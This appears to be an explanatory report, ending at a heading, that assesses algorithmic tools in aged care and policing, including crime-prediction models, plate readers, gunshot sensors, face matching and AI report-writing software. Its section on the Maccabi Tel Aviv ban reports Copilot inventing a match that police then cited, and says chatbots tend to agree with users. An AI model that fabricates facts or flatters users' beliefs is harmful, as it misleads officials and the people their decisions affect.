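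The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that an outside organisation examined the data before the system went live, but that no care provider, advocacy group or expert audited the results. Senator David Pocock suggested having clinicians independently assess what people need in a sample of cases. Requests to review a decision have risen almost sixfold, according to Liao, who writes for an Australian guide to aged care. The increase is a sign of dissatisfaction, but it doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because people rarely ask for a review when they get more than they need.

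### The ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his own inquiry on 26 October 2026, which found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably. The law gives assessors no power to replace the algorithm's decision, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also said the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

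Anderson connected the case to Robodebt. After that scandal, the Royal Commission recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson found that the department had followed neither recommendation, and he called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before his report, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

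The comparison has limits, because Robodebt's demands had no basis in law, whereas Support at Home operates under an act passed by Parliament. Some of the people who complain about their level may also have the right one. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. He did show that a person who gets the wrong level has no adequate way to have it corrected, which is a serious fault whatever the error rate.

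The department replied that it had trialled the questions on 22,000 people and used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. More assessments don't solve the problem unless somebody compares the results with what people needed.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important would change the law so that the officials who approve care could substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets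 funding levels and priority, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

In November, a Senate committee went further than the government and called for an immediate law change to let clinicians override the algorithms. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, and senators argued that the tools often underestimate what people need, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. That figure excludes anyone who needs level 5 but was assessed at level 3 and receives the full level 3 amount, because the programme's records show them as having all the care they need.

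## Do crime-prediction tools predict crime, and do they reduce it?

Crime-prediction tools learn from police records, which are incomplete. If a victim doesn't report a burglary, or no officer sees a drug sale, the crime never enters the data. Recorded crime is only a proxy for actual crime, and its accuracy depends on who calls the police and where officers look.

Some tools score places, such as city blocks, by the risk of a crime there during the next shift or month. Others score people by the risk that they will offend or become victims. Both make forecasts, whereas licence-plate cameras and gunshot sensors alert officers to something that has just happened. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) treats place-based prediction as an extension of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where crime clusters and is backed by some of the strongest evidence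 in criminology. A place-based tool is therefore worth buying only if it improves on a map of recent crimes, which most large police forces already have.

### When patrols create the data

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a tool that learns from the crimes officers discover on the patrols it recommends. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. Police have recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. Each day the force sends out one officer, who has a 60% chance of going to A, matching its share of the records.

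chance of a new record in A = 0.6 × 10% = 6%

chance of a new record in B = 0.4 × 10% = 4%

New records arrive in the same 60:40 ratio as the old ones, so nothing in the data moves the split back to 50:50, even though the two districts are identical. Luck can also change the split, because a run of discoveries in A brings A more patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting records. If the districts start with 60 and 40 records, A's share has a 95% chance of settling between about 50% and 69%. If they start with only 6 and 4, that range widens to about 30% to 86%.

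If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, it never goes to B again, and A's share of the records rises towards 100%.

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of the discoveries before the tool learns from them. The force keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. It therefore keeps 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B:

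A: 0.6 × 10% × 0.4 = 2.4%

B: 0.4 × 10% × 0.6 = 2.4%

The table shows the average result of each rule after 1,000 patrols.

| Rule | New records in A | New records in B | A's share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol in proportion to records | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Always patrol the district with more records | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Patrol in proportion, with the correction | 24 | 24 | 57% |

With the correction, A's share keeps falling towards 50%. If the districts had different crime rates, the shares would move towards the true ratio instead. The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people in A than in B for the same behaviour, the corrected data will still exaggerate crime in A.

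Small differences between districts can also grow. Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. If patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, all of them eventually go to B, although B has only 52% of the crime. This may take a very long time. If each district starts with 50 records, B's share of patrols would reach only about 61% after nearly 13,000 new records. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the tool discards old records.

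Kristian Lum and William Isaac had earlier simulated such a loop for drug crime in Oakland, California, as Ensign and colleagues recount. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial place-based tool, and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most records and 7 in a randomly chosen area, but estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. When the simulated police followed the predictions and fed their discoveries back into the tool, it kept sending them to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated rate of drug use.

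Drug crime is close to the worst case, because buyers and sellers rarely call the police. Defenders of place-based tools reply that a tool trained on burglaries and car thefts learns mostly from victims, who can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. The model largely supports this. If victims' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the district with an 11% crime rate gets 53.6% of patrols, slightly more than its 52.4% share of crime. If one district has twice as much crime as the other, it gets 73% of patrols for 67% of the crime. These errors are modest, but the calculation assumes that victims in both districts are equally likely to call. If people in one district have stopped calling the police, the tool will underestimate crime there even without a feedback loop.

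### The Los Angeles trial

For Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, the question was whether an algorithm could beat the crime analysts whom police already employed. Their algorithm treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. It divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates for each:

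crime rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × time since that crime)

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the extra risk fades. Each day the algorithm picked the 20 boxes with the highest predicted crime rates for each shift, and an analyst picked another 20.

To compare the maps' accuracy, the researchers counted crimes in each map's boxes on days when patrol officers did not have that map. The Los Angeles figures cover burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, while those for Kent, in England, cover a somewhat different mix of crimes.

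| Share of crimes that fell inside the boxes | Algorithm | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |

Boxes chosen at random would have contained about 1% of crimes in Los Angeles and 0.1% in Kent, so the algorithm did predict where crime would be recorded. It also predicted this better than the analysts did.

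These percentages measure recall, and precision was much lower. Over 117 days in Los Angeles, the algorithm drew about 4,680 boxes and 46 crimes occurred in them, so roughly 99 boxes in 100 had none. The Markup compared 23,631 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate under 0.5%. But any forecast for one block and one shift will have a low success rate, and the Los Angeles analyst's was about 0.4%. To judge the software, we would need to know how often officers in Plainfield would have been right if they had chosen the places themselves.

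Predicting a crime is useful to the public only if the police can then prevent it. In three Los Angeles divisions, Mohler and colleagues randomly chose each day whether officers would get a map made by an algorithm or one made by a crime analyst. Neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds of map. Officers patrolled the boxes marked on the maps when they had time. On the algorithm's days, each 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At normal patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The effect on the analysts' days was about half as large and not statistically significant.

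Mohler and colleagues calculated the 7.4% against no patrolling of the boxes at all, although CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, describes it as a gain over patrols guided by analysts. The evidence that the algorithm beat the analysts at reducing crime is weak. The estimated reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol was 0.98 crimes with the algorithm and 0.47 with the analysts. The difference of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67, so chance could easily explain it. In Foothill Division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's maps and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily average was 8.7 crimes with the algorithm's maps and 8.9 with the analyst's.

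The trial also randomised only the maps, not the time officers spent in the boxes. On a day with many crimes, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol the boxes, so heavy patrolling would coincide with low crime even if it prevented no crime.

Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. These ties are a reason to want an independent trial. Police in Kent, where the algorithm had predicted crime better than the analyst, later cancelled their PredPol contract because they found it "challenging" to show that the program reduced crime.

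### Shreveport and Chicago

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by the research organisation RAND, covers an independent trial. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a model that estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month for each 400-by-400-foot square. Maps showed squares with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. Three districts used these maps in 2012, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. All six had overtime money for special operations.

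RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. With only six districts and crime counts that varied widely from month to month, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The districts also didn't carry out the plan. Commanders never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% during the trial.

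In the first four months of the trial, two districts under one commander had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. Officers there stopped people for minor violations, asked them about local property crimes and interviewed neighbours after a burglary. They also worked more hours than officers in the third district, which saw no significant change. The tactics, the extra hours or chance could explain the difference, since RAND found it by looking at only part of the trial. The maps may have added little. The predicted hot spots changed so slowly that the department needed to run its model only once a month, and officers asked for recent arrests and 911 calls to be added to the maps.

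In 2013, Chicago's police department used an algorithm to list 426 people at the highest risk of gun violence. It gave their names to local commanders, who were to intervene before anyone was shot. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Listed people were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Some officers may have used the list to find suspects, according to the paper.

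Bryan reported in *CPD’s ‘Heat List’ Should Be More Transparent, Police Researcher Says* that the department replied that the study relied on outdated information. The department said a later list included three out of four people shot in 2016 and 80% of those arrested over shootings, but Chicago magazine noted that nobody outside the department could verify these figures. If the figure for victims is right, the list was good at identifying people in danger, but it had not kept them from being shot. The figure for arrests is harder to interpret. If detectives start with the list when looking for a suspect, more of the people they arrest will be on it, and the list will look more accurate than it is.

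John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, told ABC7 Chicago that nobody should be surprised if just handing out a list achieves little. Wisconsin's schools had the same problem with their dropout scores.

### Bristol's child-exploitation scores

Avon and Somerset Police, the force that covers Bristol in south-west England, went further than most forces in using predictive models. It created at least 23, including ones to predict who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse, according to Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. The force's own page, *Data science*, says it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013 and that officers make every decision.

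In 2016, the force and Bristol City Council launched the Think Family Database. It now holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. The records include police intelligence, mental health records, housing status and free school meals. Gary Davies, a former police officer who led the project, wanted to identify families before they reached a crisis. A school might know that a child was missing lessons, and the police might know that she had seen violence at home, but neither fact alone would be enough to get her help.

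The team also built models to score children's risk of exploitation. It trained the sexual exploitation model on anonymised data about roughly 1,000 children whom the charity Barnardo's knew to have been abused. The model gave higher scores to children who had gone missing, were persistently absent from school, had mental health problems or had links to people already thought to be victims or abusers. A similar model for criminal exploitation, such as gangs using children to carry drugs, also used data on rent arrears and free school meals. Researchers at Cardiff University warned in 2018 that such data can be proxies for poverty.

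Davies told Wilding and Burgess that social workers were already helping most of the children with the highest scores, and that most of the output "told you what you already knew". This can happen even when a model's precision is high. Suppose a model flags 30 children and 24 of them are being exploited, a precision of 80%. If social workers already know about 23 of those 24 and none of the other six, only one of the seven children who are new to them is being exploited, a precision of 14%.

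The model's design makes this likely. Its examples of exploitation were children whom somebody had already identified, and an official record that a child was "in need" raised that child's score. A child whose abuse nobody has noticed is less likely to resemble those examples or to have such a record. A council could test whether the model helps by excluding the children its staff already know and measuring precision and recall among the rest.

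Later the scores got worse. The police wanted to use the same model across all five council areas in their region, but they couldn't get data from the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's data too. That left the model with police records, which cover victims and suspects but include few of the facts about school and home life that it had relied on. Council staff reported that children they knew to be vulnerable no longer appeared. One complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. Another carefully checked a list of 30 names but gave up because it took so long.

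Staff eventually described the models as "not fit for operational use", and the council stopped using them in 2023. The non-profit Social Finance reviewed the project that year and called the risk scores its weakest part, but found that the database of combined records itself helped child-protection staff and could lead to quicker responses.

The reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Davies says the scores did little harm because staff neither understood nor valued them. The Bristol Cable reports that social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and that safeguarding staff in schools could see them too. The council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. The council and the police appear to have kept no record of why they dropped the models, so it may be impossible to find out whether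 any child missed out on help.

### The force's own performance figures

The force also released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models it had used or tested between 2017 and 2024. Wilding and Burgess gave the scores to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision and that some of the measures shifted sharply over time, which it said was not typical of well-run models. The burglary model's precision was below 10% for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged would not go on to commit a burglary.

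The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automatic audit had kept scoring it because nobody had deleted an old file. If so, the low precision didn't affect anyone, and rejecting the model was the right decision. But the force said only that it had chosen not to deploy "some" of its models, so it is unclear how many of the other weak ones officers used. Low precision is also not always a reason to reject a model. If one person in 200 on the database commits a burglary, a model with 8% precision is 16 times better than picking people at random. That might justify offering help to the people it flags, but it would hardly justify sending police to visit them.

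Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025) gives more recent figures for the force's main model of reoffending: an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9%. These imply that about 976 of every 100,000 people scored went on to reoffend, and that the model flagged 331 of them, missed 645 and wrongly flagged 107 other people. The accuracy is high mainly because so few people reoffended. A model that flagged nobody would have been right 99.0% of the time.

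The figures are also inconsistent. The force lists a fourth measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarises correct and incorrect predictions in one number from −1 to 1. The other three figures imply a value of about 0.50, but the force gives 0.71. At least one of the four must be wrong or come from different data.

Another model, for violence by adults, has a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 99.6%. Predictions of human behaviour are rarely that accurate. One possible explanation is leakage, where the data given to a model already contain the answer, for example in a note added after the new offence. A model with this flaw scores very well in tests but gives officers only information that is already on file. The force has not published enough detail to show whether this happened.

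It has also described its models inconsistently. Its website says none of them assesses how likely an individual is to commit a crime, but its 2025 list describes the reoffending model as measuring "risk of reoffending". The website also says an ethics group reviews each project, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met because no model had raised a possible ethical issue. The force checked for bias by comparing the average scores of white people and people of colour. It found no significant difference, but equal averages don't rule out bias, as the American health-cost tool showed.

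John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, asked in early 2024 what information the force held on him. It refused to tell him, but months later, after he had hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was in its Offender Management App. It has since said he has no risk score because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. He is preparing a legal challenge.

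Even correct performance figures wouldn't show whether the models have reduced crime in Avon and Somerset. That would require a comparison with similar people or areas that police handled without the scores. In a thesis on three of the force's models, Whittle found no clear standard for evaluating predictive analytics in policing. According to Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020), a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, found that British police algorithms often lacked solid evidence of their benefits, validity or value for money. Andy Marsh, who was chief constable while the force expanded its use of prediction, now runs the College of Policing, which hosts the national PoliceAI centre. He says the college will test tools rigorously before spreading the ones that work. Avon and Somerset Police says it is looking for an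 independent reviewer for its models.

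## Do police alert and report-writing tools give officers what they need?

Licence-plate alerts, gunshot alerts, face matches and draft reports can often be checked against the facts straight away, unlike crime forecasts. But most of the figures that vendors and police forces quote for these tools don't come from such checks.

| Tool | Figure quoted | What an officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-plate reader | Plates read, alerts sent | A car that police still want, and the reason |
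| Gunshot sensor | Share of alerts that are accurate | A victim, a witness or evidence at the scene |
| Face matching | Matches found | A lead that other evidence can confirm or rule out |
| Report-writing software | Minutes saved | An accurate record of what the officer saw and did |

Drivers, suspects and defendants need much the same things from these tools as officers do, because a wrong alert can lead to a stop at gunpoint and a wrong report can help convict someone.

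### Licence-plate readers in Los Angeles

A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate to text and compares it with a "hot list" of plates linked to thefts, other crimes or missing people. If a plate matches, a nearby officer gets an alert. The alert doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list, so under Los Angeles police policy, officers should try to verify the record before stopping anyone.

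The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined license-plate alerts from August and September 2025. The department's cameras read about 211 million plates in those two months. Outcomes were available only for the Axon-supplied cameras in about 1,500 police cars.

| Alerts from in-car cameras | Number |
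|---|---|
| Different plates that set off an alert | 5,911 |
| No action recorded | 4,575 |
| Recorded action didn't fit what happened | 1,182 |
| Stolen car recovered | 337 |
| Plate read correctly, but car not stolen | 161 |
| Stop that ended in an arrest | 68 |

Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives an error rate of 32.3%, a figure that doesn't appear in the audit. It seems to come from this calculation:

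161 ÷ (161 + 337) = 32.3%

The calculation counts only alerts that ended in a recovery or a finding that the car wasn't stolen. If the 68 arrests are separate from the recoveries, including them lowers the share to 28%. Dividing by all 5,911 plates gives 2.7%, but that is probably too low, because nobody recorded whether most of those cars were stolen. The categories also add up to more than 5,911, and the inspector general warns that the data aren't a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. The true error rate is unknown, but 161 mistakes in two months is a lot.

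CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* describes the 161 alerts as traffic stops. The audit reports only that officers confirmed the plate and later found that the car wasn't stolen, so some drivers may not have been stopped. A stop could be frightening. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which typically means calling for backup, drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. The audit doesn't report how many innocent drivers were stopped this way.

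In all 161 cases, the camera had read the plate correctly but the record was wrong. A stolen car stays on California's state list until the agency that entered it removes it. If the agency doesn't do this after the car is found, the owner can set off an alert by driving it.

A few out-of-date records can cause many wrong alerts, because recovered cars are probably on the road more than stolen ones. In an invented example, a hot list of stolen cars has 1,000 plates, but 20 of those cars have been recovered. On a given day, police cameras see 1% of the stolen cars, since thieves hide or strip many of them, and 10% of the recovered ones. That makes about ten correct alerts and two wrong ones, so about 17% of alerts are wrong even though 98% of the list is correct. Better cameras would not prevent these wrong alerts, because the errors are in the list.

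Such errors also spread to other police departments that use the list. 404 Media reports that police in Minnesota tracked Joel Feder, an editor at a car website, for days and then pulled him over. A police department in California had entered the plate of the car he was reviewing as stolen.

Officers also need alerts they have time to act on. The Los Angeles software records "no action taken" unless an officer selects something else, so the 4,575 include cases where officers were busy as well as cases where they saw no reason to act. In Oakland, Flock Safety's cameras produced over 1.09 million alerts in 2025, or about two a minute. Police there left some stolen-car alerts switched off because they couldn't respond to them all, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*.

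### Why Los Angeles stopped using Flock

On 11 July 2026, the day after the audit's date, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) stopped using Flock's 138 cameras in the city. Some coverage linked the decision to the audit, but the 161 wrong alerts came from Axon's cameras. The department said it stopped over control of the data. Its agreement with Flock had expired in June, and its chief information officer, Dean Gialamas, said it wanted "very clear terms about who owns the data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026).

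The expired agreement let Flock keep the rights to recordings and use them for any purpose. Investigators also used Flock's application to search plates read by Axon's cameras, and the inspector general found no written agreement covering Flock's access to that data. California bars its police from sharing plate data with federal agencies, but residents feared that immigration officers would get it. CBS News reports that out-of-state agencies searched the sheriff's data in nearby Ventura County more than 364,000 times in about two months without his office's knowledge. Of those searches, 299 mentioned immigration enforcement. Flock says that its technology complies with California law and that the LAPD's concerns are "misconceptions".

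Fortune (2026) reports that the LAPD kept its Axon and Motorola cameras and that its chief, Jim McDonnell, still calls plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool". Dropping Flock may protect drivers' privacy, but it does not correct outdated records. The Police Commission did vote to standardise how officers record stops that follow an alert, which would make it possible to calculate a proper error rate.

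### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector, uses microphones on rooftops and poles to locate loud bangs. Its staff listen to the recordings before they alert the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, has claimed 97% accuracy. Chicago's inspector general looked at 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%.

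Both figures can be right. SoundThinking treats an alert as correct unless its police customers report an error, while the inspector general counted only alerts after which officers found evidence of a gun crime. Suppose officers respond to 1,000 alerts. They find evidence of a gun crime for 90, establish that 30 were fireworks or other noises, and find no evidence either way for the other 880.

company's measure = (1,000 − 30) ÷ 1,000 = 97%

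inspector general's measure = 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9%

The 880 unexplained alerts account for the whole gap. The 9% is closer to how often officers will find anything at the scene, which is what they need to know. It isn't the tool's precision at detecting gunfire, because some of the unexplained alerts were probably real shots. A gunman can drive off and leave no casings. New York City's comptroller used a similar measure in a 2024 audit and found that officers confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month.

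A low rate could still be acceptable if the alerts saved lives, because some victims are shot where nobody calls for help. But the visits take officers away from other work. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares compared Chicago's police districts before and after they got the sensors, and found that dispatchers sent officers to urgent 911 calls about a minute later with the sensors in use. In Kansas City, Eric Piza and colleagues found that police collected more ballistic evidence with the sensors, but shootings did not fall. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024.

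### Face matching

Face-matching software converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers, then ranks the photos in a database by how close their numbers are to that list. Some photo will always rank first, even if the person police are looking for isn't in the database, so the top result is only a candidate.

A large database makes this worse. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of ten million driving-licence photos would then produce about 100 wrong matches and at most one correct match. Blurred or badly lit footage adds more errors.

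Police often test a candidate suggested by facial recognition software by showing the photo to a witness in a line-up. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the software has picked someone who looks like the culprit, and an honest witness may choose that person for the same reason. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over a watch theft after a store's security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, picked his photo from a line-up. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking after the victim picked out an old photo of her. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

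The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after a face match. Police forces don't publish how many searches they run or how many lead to a correct arrest, so this count can't be turned into an error rate. In several of these cases, police could have found the mistake by checking an alibi or comparing the suspect's build with the video.

Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face match, or a line-up that directly follows one, without independent evidence. Rules elsewhere in the United States vary by state and city. The European Union has mostly banned live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and terrorists. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded images, like the one that led police to Williams.

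### Draft One and the time it takes to write a report

Axon also sells Draft One, which writes police reports from the audio recorded by an officer's body camera. Software transcribes the recording, and the officer enters basic details such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. A language model from OpenAI then drafts the narrative. The officer must fill in missing facts, correct the draft and confirm that it is accurate. Axon says the system can also insert deliberate errors to make sure officers read the draft.

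Axon's advertising features a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that the figure came from officers' own estimates. KQED reports different figures from the same department, an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, which is a 65% reduction.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which 42 officers were assigned to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, Draft One made no significant difference to the time between opening a report and submitting it for review. A second analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year gave the same result.

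Reports in Manchester had previously taken an average of 55 minutes, so an 82% reduction would have saved about 45 minutes each. The trial would almost certainly have detected a saving that large. Adams and colleagues planned it to detect a saving of ten minutes, but their calculation treated every report as independent, even though each officer wrote about nine of them and some officers are always slower than others. The trial could therefore have missed a saving of a few minutes. It also covered only one department and officers who were new to the tool.

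The conflicting results may partly reflect what each department timed. An officer in Lafayette, Indiana, quoted by Axon (2025), says that a report that used to take 25 to 30 minutes now appears "in a few seconds", but that is the time to a first draft. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because checking the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to EFF. In Fort Collins, officers may also have chosen the tool for simpler incidents, which would make it look faster than it is. The Manchester trial avoided this problem by randomly selecting which officers used the tool.

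### The draft as evidence

Even a real saving of 15 minutes might not be worthwhile if it made reports less reliable. Prosecutors use a police report to decide whether to charge someone, and defence lawyers compare it with the officer's testimony, which may come a year later.

Adams and other researchers later gave 92 senior officers a set of 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted. According to the ACLU, they rated both kinds about equally overall but rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy. The difference would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Adams considers the lower accuracy ratings the most important finding.

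Officers rated how accurate the reports seemed, which is weaker evidence than a count of errors against the video. Accuracy was also one of five qualities they rated. If Draft One had no effect on any of them, and the ratings were independent, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for accuracy. An earlier study by the vendor, Axon (2024), found that Draft One improved terminology and coherence. The two studies are compatible because a well-written report can still contain errors.

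Report-writing software works from sound, so it misses a suspect reaching for a pocket unless someone mentions it. Manchester's officers were trained to describe aloud what they were doing and seeing, which helps but isn't always possible during a struggle. The microphone can also pick up speech the officer didn't hear. The COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, says users count this as a benefit, and such speech is useful to a detective. But whether a search was lawful often depends on what the officer knew at the time, and a report that includes words he never noticed can make his suspicion look better founded than it was.

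Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. If he writes his own account first, a court can compare it with the recording to help judge how reliable his memory is. That comparison is less useful when he edits a draft based on the recording, because his report will tend to match the recording whether or not he remembers the event. Unless the department keeps the tool's first draft, nobody can tell which words the officer wrote.

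### Copilot and the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban

Police can also introduce errors by using a general chatbot for research. In October 2025, a safety group run by Birmingham City Council advised that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The group acted on advice from West Midlands Police, who had concluded that the fans were unusually dangerous, mainly because of disorder when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024.

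In a later report to the group, the force listed a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. The error came from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the result of an inquiry by MPs. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told the MPs that the error had not come from AI, then wrote to correct himself. The committee concluded that he had not been told about Copilot, whose use was unauthorised, and that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

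The invented match appeared in a report for a meeting on 24 October, after the group had made its decision on 16 October, so it didn't cause the ban. But the committee found that a letter the force sent on 10 October also contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The letter said that people had been thrown into the river. Dutch police told Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had been thrown into a canal. The committee doesn't specify which of the false claims came from Copilot.

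In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, Cooke (2026) attributes the force's assessment partly to confirmation bias. Officers expected the fans to cause trouble and overstated the supporting evidence. A chatbot is risky here because it can quickly supply plausible details that fit what someone already believes, and its tendency to agree with users may make this worse. But the force also had official Dutch reports that contradicted its account, so better software alone wouldn't have corrected the error. Some of the material in the 24 October report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which might have caught the errors.

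The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a member of staff over the affair. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has reached no findings.

Officers may still misuse a chatbot that their force has authorised. Derbyshire's force allowed officers to use Copilot from May 2025 to draft reports and summarise information, on condition that they entered no operational or personal data. The IOPC (2026) is investigating a detective there who allegedly entered such data and used Copilot to assess risks and justify decisions in criminal cases. Luck reports in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* that the IOPC's head, Rachel Watson, has warned that misuse of AI could cause trials to collapse. Police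 would then lose far more time than the chatbot had saved.

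## Can human reviewers correct a tool with the wrong target?

Police forces expect officers to check what a chatbot tells them, and agencies that use scores or flags usually say that a member of staff makes the final decision. That person can correct the tool only if she has information it lacks, time to consider that information, and the authority to disagree without being penalised. Cigna's doctors lacked the time, and Australia's aged care assessors have lost the authority to disagree. The clinicians who confirm refusals in Medicare's WISeR pilot work for companies that earn nothing from an approval.

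Even a reviewer who has all of these can make the results worse. Suppose a tool gives the wrong answer in 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who spots half of those errors corrects 10. If she also overrules 15% of the 80 right answers, she adds 12 errors, and the total rises from 20 to 22. With this tool, review reduces errors only if she is more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

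### Correcting a case and correcting the target

A reviewer can be good at catching errors in a tool's scores without changing what the tool predicts. Suppose a nurse using the American care-management tool that predicts patients' costs notices that a patient's score is too low because last year's hospital bills are missing. She adds them, and the score rises to a better prediction of what the patient will cost. But the tool still underrates the needs of sick people on whom the health system spends little.

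To correct for that, she would have to set the predicted cost aside and judge how ill each patient is. But if her manager assesses her by how well her choices match later spending, doing this will make her look worse at her job. STAT's report on UnitedHealth's length-of-stay targets describes a real case of this pressure.

A nurse who is free to use her own judgement can correct only the cases she sees. She may never see the patients whom the tool ranked too low, and next year's scores will have the same fault unless the hospital changes the outcome the tool is trained to predict.

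### Green's argument against oversight rules

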